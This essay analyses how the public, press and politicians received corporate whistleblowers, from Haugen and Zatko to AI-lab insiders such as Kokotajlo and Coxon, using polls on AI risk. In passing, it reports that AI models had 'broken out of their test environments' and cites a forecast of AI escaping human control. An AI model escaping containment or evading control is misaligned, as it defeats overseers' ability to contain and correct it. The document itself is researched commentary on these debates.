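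Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the SEC and other federal agencies, alleging that Twitter had weak security and had misled regulators about it. *The Washington Post* and CNN published it in August. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had fired him for poor performance. Senators from both parties received him warmly. Elon Musk, who was trying to get out of buying Twitter, used the complaint in court, which gave skeptics a reason to ask whose interests it served. *The New Yorker* reported that consulting firms had offered Zatko's acquaintances money for information about him.

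### Haugen's documents and testimony

Haugen, a product manager, secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal research, according to the media institute Poynter. Some of the research concerned how Instagram, which Facebook owns, affected teenagers' body image. She quit in May 2021. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) recounts that she filed complaints with the SEC and gave documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them in September. She revealed her name on the television program *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Media outlets around the world published more of the documents, the "Facebook Papers," on October 25, according to Morris's *How Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen became the company's worst nightmare* (2021).

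Haugen's complaints to the SEC alleged that Facebook had misled its investors, which is illegal, whereas no law clearly forbids a company to make teenagers feel worse about themselves. The SEC could therefore investigate the complaints even if researchers continued to dispute the harm to teenagers.

Both parties took up Frances Haugen's case. The transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2021) lists ten Republicans and seven Democrats as present. Haugen had met the subcommittee's top Democrat and top Republican before the leak became public, so neither party first heard about her from the other. In *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she told senators that she had joined Facebook because she thought it could "bring out the best in us." A loyal member might introduce a criticism this way. Facebook rejected her claims and, as the BBC (2021) reported, said it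 had spent large sums on safety.

Republicans and Democrats also had separate reasons to distrust the company. In AP-NORC's *Americans agree misinformation is a problem, poll shows*, 79 percent of Republicans and 73 percent of Democrats said social media companies bore a great deal or quite a bit of responsibility for misinformation, though the two groups may have had different misinformation in mind.

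Haugen seems to have suffered less than Zhang for speaking out. She gave up a well-paid job, but by choice, and she told *The New York Times* that cryptocurrency investments would support her for the foreseeable future.

### Attention, belief and opinions of Facebook

Three polls that autumn measured different parts of the public's reaction. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021) covers 2,200 adults interviewed from October 8 to 12. Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021) covers 1,000 Americans and 1,545 Canadians interviewed from October 8 to 10. SSRS's *Three out of four adults think Facebook is making society worse* reports a November poll for CNN, and The Hill's *3 in 4 say Facebook is making society worse* gives that poll's results by party.

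| What the poll measured | Pollster | All US adults (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard "a lot" or "some" about the testimony | Morning Consult | 57 | 65 | 57 |
| Thought Haugen's claims were true | Leger | 59 | – | – |
| Favorable / unfavorable view of Facebook | Morning Consult | 55 / 39 | 58 / 36 | 54 / 41 |
| Thought Facebook makes society worse | SSRS | 76 | 70 | 82 |

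A quarter of adults had heard nothing about the testimony. More people had heard at least some news about a six-hour outage of Facebook and Instagram the day before (65 percent) than about the testimony itself. Only 42 percent had heard that much about the internal report on Instagram and teenagers, the subject of the testimony's best-known charge. A named person on television apparently reached people whom the newspaper stories had not, although the testimony was also fresher in their minds. Among adults aged 65 and over, 72 percent had heard at least some news of the testimony, compared with 48 percent of those under 35.

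Most Americans and Canadians believed Haugen's claims. Statista's *Share of adults in Canada and the United States who believe whistleblower* reports that 17 percent of Americans did not believe them. In Canada, 64 percent believed her and 10 percent did not. In the United States, 76 percent either believed or disbelieved her, but only 57 percent had heard more than a little about her testimony. If the samples behind these two figures were alike, about a fifth of Americans judged her claims without knowing much about them. Their answers probably reflected what they already thought of Facebook.

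No pollster seems to have asked whether people admired Haugen, thought she was honest or would have copied the documents themselves, so the share who believed her, 59 percent, should not be treated as an approval rating.

Most people liked Facebook, and most also thought it harmed society. In Leger's poll, 82 percent of Americans said Facebook could harm children, and 75 percent said it kept them in touch with loved ones. Many people evidently valued the product for themselves but worried about its effect on others. Michigan Public's *Here are 4 key points from the Facebook whistleblower's testimony* (2021) described the company as facing a "historic crisis," a description that fit its standing in Washington better than its standing among users.

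There is little evidence that Haugen caused the public's distrust of Facebook. Piacenza (2021), in *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America*, reports that 18 percent of adults viewed Facebook unfavorably before the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018 and 35 percent did by early October 2021. Nearly all of that rise must have come before most people had heard of Haugen. Wylie's disclosure may have started the rise, but it cannot explain all of it because many other scandals followed. Piacenza thought the new scandal was "just another drop in the bucket" for most consumers, though she was writing only two days after Haugen's testimony.

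In Morning Consult's *Facebook's Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021), 60 percent agreed with Haugen that Facebook did too little to protect its users, while 19 percent said it did enough. Sixty-eight percent wanted a law requiring the company to publish its internal research. Without answers to the same questions from before the leak, these figures cannot show that Haugen persuaded anyone. Hendrix (2022), in *Survey*, suggests that Americans did not need to see the leaked evidence to be critical of Facebook.

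### Criticism of Haugen's helpers

Within days of the interview, critics began to focus on Haugen's supporters. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, lists these supporters. A consulting firm founded by Bill Burton, a former spokesman for President Obama, advised her on communications. The law professor Larry Lessig, once a Democratic presidential candidate, gave her free legal and communications help. Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, had given money to Whistleblower Aid, which represented her, and his philanthropic organization paid for her communications in Europe. A conservative podcaster called her disclosures a "trojan horse" for censorship of conservatives, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald worried that the left was using her for the same purpose.

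Critics objected to Haugen's motives and the policies she favored, but InfluenceWatch does not dispute that the documents were genuine. The professional help Haugen received is also weak evidence of a partisan motive, because someone who accuses one of the world's richest companies needs lawyers and will face the company's publicists.

Berezin's *Regulating Facebook* describes an experiment that tested an attack of this kind. On November 17 and 18, 2021, researchers divided 1,199 American adults into six groups. One group read only an unrelated message. The other five read a text in which the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro called Haugen "a partisan activist," mentioned her donations to Democrats and urged Congress to reject her call for regulation. Four of those groups then each read a different reply, and the fifth read an unrelated message.

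Support for stricter regulation of Facebook was 10 points lower among people who read the attack without a reply than among those who never saw the attack. Among Trump voters it was 20 points lower, while Biden voters hardly reacted. Republicans and Democrats had barely differed on regulation in a survey just before the experiment, so the attack created a party division.

However, Berezin's experiment measured support for regulation, not opinions of Haugen. The attack also argued directly against regulation, so some of its effect may have been unrelated to her. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people, and a 10-point difference between groups of that size is barely statistically significant.

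Two of the four replies to the attack, one quoting a Republican senator and one accusing Facebook of breaking the law, restored all the support lost among Trump voters. None of the four mentioned Haugen. The senator relied on Facebook's own research, as reported by *The Wall Street Journal*. Her supporters could apparently win back support for her cause without defending her character, and her documents made that easier.

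### The limits of six famous cases

| Person and company | Route | Proof | Alleged harm | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler, Uber | Internal complaints, then a blog post | Her own account | Harassment and failure to act on it | Admiring press, no party split |
| Wylie, Cambridge Analytica | Press and authorities | Company documents | Misuse of personal data | Huge coverage, doubts about his own role and some claims |
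| Zhang, Facebook | Internal reports, a leaked memo, then the press | Her memo and internal records | Political deception, mostly abroad | Respectful press, little response from either party |
| Gebru, Google | Research paper and internal protest | Published research | Present and future risks of language models | Strong support among colleagues, questions from Democrats |
| Haugen, Facebook | Regulator, press and Congress | Tens of thousands of pages | Harm to teenagers and society, concealment | Both parties receptive, later attacks from conservatives |
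| Zatko, Twitter | Regulators and Congress, with wide press coverage | Detailed complaint with supporting documents | Weak security, misleading regulators | Both parties receptive, suspicion over Musk |

All six people in this table were included because they got attention, and selecting them this way can hide what got them that attention. Fowler published no documents, for example, but her case is weak evidence that whistleblowers don't need them.

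Suppose 1,000 employees disclose wrongdoing with documents and another 1,000 without them. Journalists publish 100 stories from the first group and 10 from the second, and half of the published stories in each group force a company to change. Someone who studied only the published cases would find a 50 percent success rate with or without documents. But among all the employees, 5 percent of those with documents forced a change, compared with 0.5 percent of those without. Fowler may be one of the rare people whose account was vivid and specific enough to succeed without documents.

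Even the two most similar of the six cases differ in too many ways to show why one drew more attention. Zhang and Haugen both worked at Facebook, accused it of neglecting harm it knew about, and came forward about a year apart. Haugen received far more attention in the United States. She had many more documents, complaints before a regulator, professional publicists and a Senate hearing, and her best-known charge concerned American teenagers, while Zhang's concerned voters in Honduras. Facebook had also fired Zhang, which let it present her as a poor performer. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and so could the order of the cases, since Zhang came first and may have prepared journalists for Haugen.

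Even five yes-or-no differences between cases, such as whether the person had documents or had lost their job, produce 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six of them. A better study would start from a full list of people who sought help, such as the clients of a whistleblower charity, and follow both those who became famous and those whom journalists turned away.

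## Cases from AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, several current and former employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly criticized those companies. Unlike Haugen, most warned of disasters that had not happened, and few had internal documents to show. Politicians from both American parties took many of the warnings seriously. Critics of these employees have mostly questioned their motives.

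| Person and role | Route | Proof | Alleged harm | Personal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, co-leader of a safety team at OpenAI | Posts on X, 2024 | His own account | Neglected safety work, future danger | His job, though he soon joined Anthropic |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, researcher at OpenAI | Press and an open letter, 2024 | His own account, leaked exit agreements | Silencing of former staff, future danger | His job, and equity he was ready to lose |
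| Suchir Balaji, researcher at OpenAI | Press, 2024 | His own account, a published legal argument | Copyright infringement, already committed | His job |
| Mrinank Sharma, safety researcher at Anthropic | Public resignation, 2026 | His own account | Future danger | His job |
| Jacob Coxon, researcher at Anthropic who trained models | Press and posts on X, 2026 | His own account, partly confirmed by colleagues | Future danger | His job and unvested equity |
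| David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Public criticism on leaving, 2026 | His own account | A "broken" culture | His job |

### OpenAI in 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost both leaders of the team it had created to control future AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, left on friendly terms and said he was confident that OpenAI would build such systems safely. Jan Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees.

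Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. The company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though his equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his wealth, according to *The New York Times*. After the news site Vox revealed the agreements, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI withdrew the threat.

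Kokotajlo therefore did not have to give up the money. But he expected to lose it when he refused, which is as good a sign of sincerity as an actual loss would have been. Journalists could also check the agreements, though nobody could do the same for whether OpenAI would act responsibly with systems it had not yet built. The company changed its policy within days of the Vox report.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter asked AI companies to do four things:

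- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the companies over risks.
- Create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization.
- Support a culture in which employees can criticize the company openly.
- Refrain from retaliating against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks they were warning about were not yet regulated. *The New York Times* nevertheless wrote that they were "blowing the whistle".

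OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was important. Joshua Achiam, a researcher there, thought employees should be free to speak about risk but objected to the letter's request about confidential information. He argued on X that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions if those staff reserved the right to talk about the discussions later. Someone could share his concern about trust among colleagues and still believe everything the letter said about the danger.

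Politicians from both parties sided with the insiders. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged employees from talking to regulators. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican, took up the complaint, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, questioned OpenAI about its treatment of whistleblowers. That September William Saunders, who had signed the letter, testified to a Senate subcommittee led by a Democrat and a Republican. In May 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers, with co-sponsors from both parties. Politicians can agree more easily on protecting people who speak out than on slowing AI development, so this support does not show that the senators accepted the forecasts.

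### From Balaji to Sharma

Suchir Balaji, who had helped collect the data for OpenAI's models, told *The New York Times* in October 2024 that the company had broken the law by training on copyrighted material without permission. He also published an essay explaining his reasoning. OpenAI replied that the law allowed this use. The two sides largely agreed on the facts, so the dispute was about the law, and a court could in principle settle it. Balaji died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which his parents dispute. Much of the coverage that called him a whistleblower appeared after he died, so it is a poor guide to what people thought of his accusation.

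Kokotajlo turned to forecasting, and in April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might escape human control within a few years. The next month Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read it. By then Kokotajlo was a commentator whose forecasts readers could judge for themselves, and his authority depended less on what he had seen at OpenAI.

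In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew roughly 1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Two years earlier, all the current OpenAI employees who signed the *Right to Warn* letter did so anonymously. By the summer of 2026, an employee could call for caution without going against their company, although quitting and accusing the company of irresponsibility was still a much bigger step.

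### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was "acting responsibly". He was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from enormous amounts of text. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes his charge that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person.

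Coxon added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In later posts, quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026), he wrote that AI executives try to "sound sensible" in the press but "express fear privately". He thought Anthropic understood the stakes but raced ahead because it believed no one else would act responsibly. He thought the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

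The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The number of people was probably lower, because X counts views and one person can view a post more than once. Leike's resignation post had drawn 6.1 million views. By September 13, paddo counted 169 million views and 790,000 likes for Coxon's first post, or about one like for every 214 views. Neither number measures approval. People view a post because they admire it, want to mock it, or happen to see it.

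Coxon's rank and expertise cannot explain the size of his audience. Leike had been far more senior, and Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, had left Google in 2023 to warn about much the same danger. Lichtenberg points to growing hostility to data centers. In a recent poll, 64 percent of Americans said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Coxon credited timing, because AI models had recently broken out of their test environments. paddo credits the colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon. All three could be right, since people who were already worried would be more likely to share a warning that other insiders had confirmed.

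Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more than Sharma, whose warning received about a hundredth as many views.

### "Whistleblower" in the headlines

The day after the resignation, the news site Axios called Coxon an "Anthropic whistleblower" in the headline of an interview. India's *Free Press Journal* also used the word in the headline of an article by Kanchwala (2026), *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. In *Will AI kill us all?*, the British commentator Doyle (2026) described "a spectacular blaze of whistleblowing".

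Most of what Coxon published was a warning. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Stanciuc notes that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* adds that, by his own account, he revealed no secrets about what AI leaders believe.

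He can still count as a whistleblower if disclosing a danger is enough, and his statement that executives were more afraid in private than in public did draw on inside knowledge. He would find it much harder to meet the standard that the Associated Press applied to Snowden. The headlines may also have hurt him, because readers who expect a whistleblower to bring secret documents could feel cheated by a warning, even though editors chose the word.

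Going public before reporting internally also means something different here than in a case of hidden fraud. Anthropic's managers already knew that their company was racing to build more powerful AI, and Coxon thought they understood the danger. An internal report could have expressed disagreement but would have told them little new.

### The equity Coxon gave up and the equity he kept

Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic after four months, before any of his equity had vested. Employees had to stay for six months to keep any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said.

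Coxon was responding to a suspicion that few whistleblowers face, that his frightening resignation might be advertising. Employers usually accuse whistleblowers of trying to hurt the company, but some skeptics think AI companies talk about human extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon had written in his original post that it was "not a marketing stunt", and giving up the equity was better evidence of this than his word.

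He still had a financial tie to the industry through his equity in OpenAI. The equity's value might rise if his posts made AI look more powerful, but it would probably fall if they led to the ban he had suggested, so owning it is weak evidence of a selfish motive.

The dates are also in dispute. paddo cites a report that Coxon joined Anthropic only in July 2026, and critics put his time there at six weeks. If he joined in July, he stayed for ten weeks at most, and his equity was nearly four months or more from vesting. He would have given up equity either way, but he would have had even less time to observe Anthropic from the inside. *Fortune*'s headline made his time there sound much longer by referring to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", though he spent most of those years at OpenAI.

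No dollar value is available to compare with Kokotajlo's $1.7 million, but the amount could have been large because both companies were preparing to go public. Coxon also gained something by leaving. He told *Wired* that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditing organization, and *Gizmodo* remarked that he would have more choices than a week earlier.

### Colleagues who agreed

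Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied within hours. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he judged current models to be low-risk.

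Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, supported Coxon's account, which Benton called "broadly accurate". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei had just published an essay in which he favored pacing AI development but ruled out a halt to training. paddo concludes that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but rejected his solution.

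Hubinger's reply is strong evidence for Coxon's claim that people who build AI think it could kill everyone, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Hubinger called his figure a personal view, and it did not come from an experiment. The two men also used different deadlines. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036. In paddo's summary, however, Hubinger's figure is for "this decade", and *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* (Williamson, 2026) gives Coxon a later deadline than he wrote.

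According to paddo, nobody senior at either company publicly said that Coxon was wrong. Some of his former colleagues may still have disapproved, since anyone who resented him had good reason to keep quiet while millions of people were reading the replies. Agreeing with a warning also does not show a willingness to make the same sacrifice, since Hubinger, Marks and Benton kept their jobs.

### Politicians from both parties

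Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who usually votes with the Democrats, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg considers their response more bipartisan than the reaction to any earlier insider's warning.

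All these politicians were reacting to the danger rather than judging Coxon's character. According to paddo, Sanders had been working on his bill before the resignation, so Coxon gave him a new argument for a position he already held.

### What the press made of his motives

Coxon's critics already had an explanation available for why an insider would say such things. Ten months earlier, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks had blamed distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025). "Doomer" is a mocking word for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. Sacks was referring to a network funded by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and spends heavily on AI safety.

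The AI researcher Goertzel (2026) makes this argument about Coxon most fully in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. In 2021, before he worked on large language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. Goertzel also repeats a claim by the Capital Research Center, the conservative group behind the InfluenceWatch page on Haugen, that a foundation close to the movement awarded Coxon $20,159 in 2022. He concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip". He concludes that Coxon was a longtime believer who joined the companies and then chose when to speak, with a movement's help.

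Even Goertzel thinks Coxon's fear is "heartfelt". If the history is right, Coxon was already worried when he joined. That would not make him a liar, but it would make his fear on leaving weaker evidence about what he saw inside the company than the fear of someone who joined unworried, whose mind was probably changed by something there. His earlier beliefs matter much less for his claim about what executives say in private, because he could hear that whatever he believed beforehand. Goertzel also has an interest in the dispute, because he leads an effort to build human-level AI.

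Other critics pointed to signs of planning. *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary arrangement with the press. Later that month, the technology publication Pirate Wires made a more damaging accusation. Citing unnamed sources, it alleged that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with any outside organization. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the accusation to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*.

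Haugen had professional helpers too. Falsely denying help would be worse than having it, because the denial would bear directly on Coxon's honesty. But the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and a firm that books interviews for a suddenly famous person may have had no part in that person's decision to resign. Hubinger's agreement would still count even if the whole allegation were true.

The conservative site RedState picked up the story under the headline *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Another conservative site, Townhall, had published Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) two days after Coxon's posts. In its full headline, the story "just got a lot more complicated", and its keywords included "AI fearmongering". Williamson's article for Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, reported the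 warning without suspicion. Technology publications were often mocking, as in *Gizmodo*'s "Doomlord" and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw*.

| Outlet or writer | Kind of outlet | Word for Coxon | Suggested motive or emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills | Mainstream news site | "Whistleblower" | Concern about safety, at a financial cost |
| Williamson | Left-wing | "Researcher" | Alarm about the danger |
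| Gizmodo | Technology | "Doomlord" | Sudden fame and a "media tour" |
| The Information | Technology business | "Doomsayer" | Effect on the AI industry |
| Bolt | Conservative | "Researcher" | A more complicated story than first reported |
| RedState | Conservative | "Whistleblower", in quotation marks | Hidden outside help |
| Goertzel | AI researcher's blog | "Long-time AGI doomer" | Planned activism, sincerely felt |

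The two conservative sites were more suspicious than the left-wing one, but a handful of articles is too few to show that the whole press divided this way. Politics alone does not explain the reactions, because Cruz is a conservative Republican and Doyle, a former presenter on the right-leaning channel GB News, embraced the word that RedState put in quotation marks.

Forlini (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, complained that Coxon had left the public anxious without telling people what to do, a criticism unrelated to his motives. He had suggested a temporary ban, but that was for governments and companies to adopt, and it gave ordinary readers little to act on.

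### David Robinson's departure

By early October, David Robinson had also quit OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson had led the writing of the company's safety reports, which describe how it tests its models and what risks it finds, so he was better placed than Coxon to know whether its practice matched its public statements. He left within a month of Coxon, but the timing alone does not show that one departure led to the other.

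Robinson criticized how OpenAI was already behaving, so outsiders could judge the criticism without waiting for a disaster. But "broken" is a general judgment, and people outside the company can test it only against specific failures, such as a safety check that managers skipped. Amodei had largely conceded Coxon's point, but OpenAI did not concede Robinson's. It replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Companies probably find it easier to agree that AI is dangerous than that their own culture is at fault.

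## Polls on AI risk, AI companies and the people who warn about them

Pollsters don't seem to have asked the public about Jacob Coxon, David Robinson or any other AI insider by name. The closest evidence comes from a few polls on whether the law should protect AI employees who speak out. About 69 percent of American voters think it should. Many more polls measure fear of AI and distrust of the companies that build it. Both are widespread, but neither shows that people trust the employees who warn about AI.

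### Support for legal protection

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank founded to advocate oversight of AI, has asked about AI whistleblowers in at least three polls. It says it wants to use public opinion to "pressure lawmakers to take action", so it has an interest in finding support.

The AI Policy Institute's newest question, in *AI Toplines* (2026), described a bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect employees who report potential safety risks or legal violations to the government. The question was fairly balanced because it gave respondents an argument for the bill, that employees are often the only people with direct knowledge of safety problems, and an argument against it, that employees could leak company secrets "under the guise of safety concerns".

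The two older polls, both from the AI Policy Institute, date from 2024. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* covers the whole country, and *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* covers California.

| Dates | Sample | Proposal | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1–5, 2024 | 1,481 US voters | Ban retaliation against AI employees who leak information to the public suggesting that their company is compromising safety | 69 in favor |
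| August 4–5, 2024 | 1,000 California voters | Protect any safety concern and include contractors, or protect only direct employees who report violations of the company's safety policy | 69 broad / 17 narrow |
| June 10–11, 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | 69 in favor / 14 against |

The identical percentages are a coincidence, because voters were asked about leaks to the public in June 2024 and about reports to the government in 2026. In the German hospital experiments, readers thought much less of a doctor who went to a newspaper than of one who went to the authorities. Support for protecting whistleblowers was no lower for public leaks, probably because people can oppose punishing a leaker without admiring the leaker.

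Support for protecting AI employees is lower than the 86 percent who told Marist they wanted stronger protection for federal employees who report fraud. The gap may be due mostly to how the questions were worded rather than to AI. Marist asked about people who report actual fraud and gave no opposing argument, whereas the 2026 question mentioned "potential" risks and the danger of leaks.

Many of the 69 percent may have favored any measure that sounded likely to make AI safer, whatever they thought of whistleblowers. In the same poll, 71 percent supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 70 percent supported cybersecurity rules for AI companies.

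The proposed act would protect employees who disclose a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, even if the company broke no law. LawAI, a legal think tank, considers the lack of such protection an important gap in existing law. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, describes it as stalled in committee. Transparency International U.S. (2025) published a letter from whistleblower groups that refuse to accept the bill in exchange for a ban on state AI laws.

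### What the California polls show about sponsors and messengers

The California poll on whistleblowers concerned Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful AI models for catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Several groups that supported AI regulation had paid for polls on the bill, and the results varied widely.

Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, reports in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) that 80 percent of registered voters nationwide wanted Newsom to sign the bill. In the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), only 52 percent of Californians wanted him to sign it, 14 percent wanted a veto and 34 percent were unsure. The institute campaigns against extreme risks from AI, so it also had an interest in a high figure. Differences in sample and wording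 must explain much of the gap.

The AI Policy Institute reduced the risk of sponsor bias in one poll by writing the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher skeptical of AI regulation. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of 1,018 likely California voters supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it. The institute's own poll in August had found 65 percent in support and 25 percent opposed, so one-sided wording probably did not create the majority.

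The joint poll also came close to testing whether voters' views depend on who is making the argument. It first asked voters which side's arguments they agreed with. It then asked again with somewhat different arguments, this time naming people and organizations on each side. The named supporters included Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the named critics included the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and London Breed.

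| Question | All voters, for supporters / opponents (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | 54 / 28 | 61 / 24 | 46 / 35 |
| Arguments with named people and organizations | 48 / 33 | 50 / 32 | 47 / 38 |

The supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 18 among Democrats, but only from 11 to 9 among Republicans. Democrats may have followed Pelosi and Breed, although the change in the arguments could also explain the fall. Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, was the closest to an AI insider on the list. The lead fell even though he and Bengio were listed, but there were too many names to isolate the effect of any one.

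### How many people fear AI

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, reports that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. In the same poll, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

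Other questions produced lower figures. Common Dreams (2026) reported one poll under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that only 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

Wording probably explains much of this range. People need much less conviction to say they are somewhat concerned about a possible threat than to call extinction likely. For example, Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who put the risk above 10 percent, could consistently be very concerned and still call extinction unlikely.

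Timing might matter too, because Jain's poll ended in early June and Coxon resigned in September. But the September warnings seem to have had little effect on general attitudes to AI. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that in March, 55 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. When Quinnipiac repeated the question in late September, the figure was 53 percent. The warnings may still have increased fear of extinction, since people can worry about the end of humanity without expecting AI to harm their daily lives.

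The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a better picture of opinion before those warnings. The University of Pennsylvania center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part both times. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. The clearest change was in opposition to new data centers nearby, which rose from 49 to 61 percent. Data centers are a local nuisance rather than one of the dangers that most AI insiders describe.

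### Differences between the parties

Concern about AI is common in both parties, but Democrats are more eager for regulation and trust AI companies less. The table also includes two polls from groups with a political interest. One is *National AI Toplines* (2025) by Demand Progress, a progressive group that campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies. The other, reported by Common Dreams, is by the progressive polling firm Data for Progress and is about a bill by two progressive lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

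| Date | Poll or report | Answer | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77 | 53 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 | 58 |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI will affect the country negatively | 45 | 38 |
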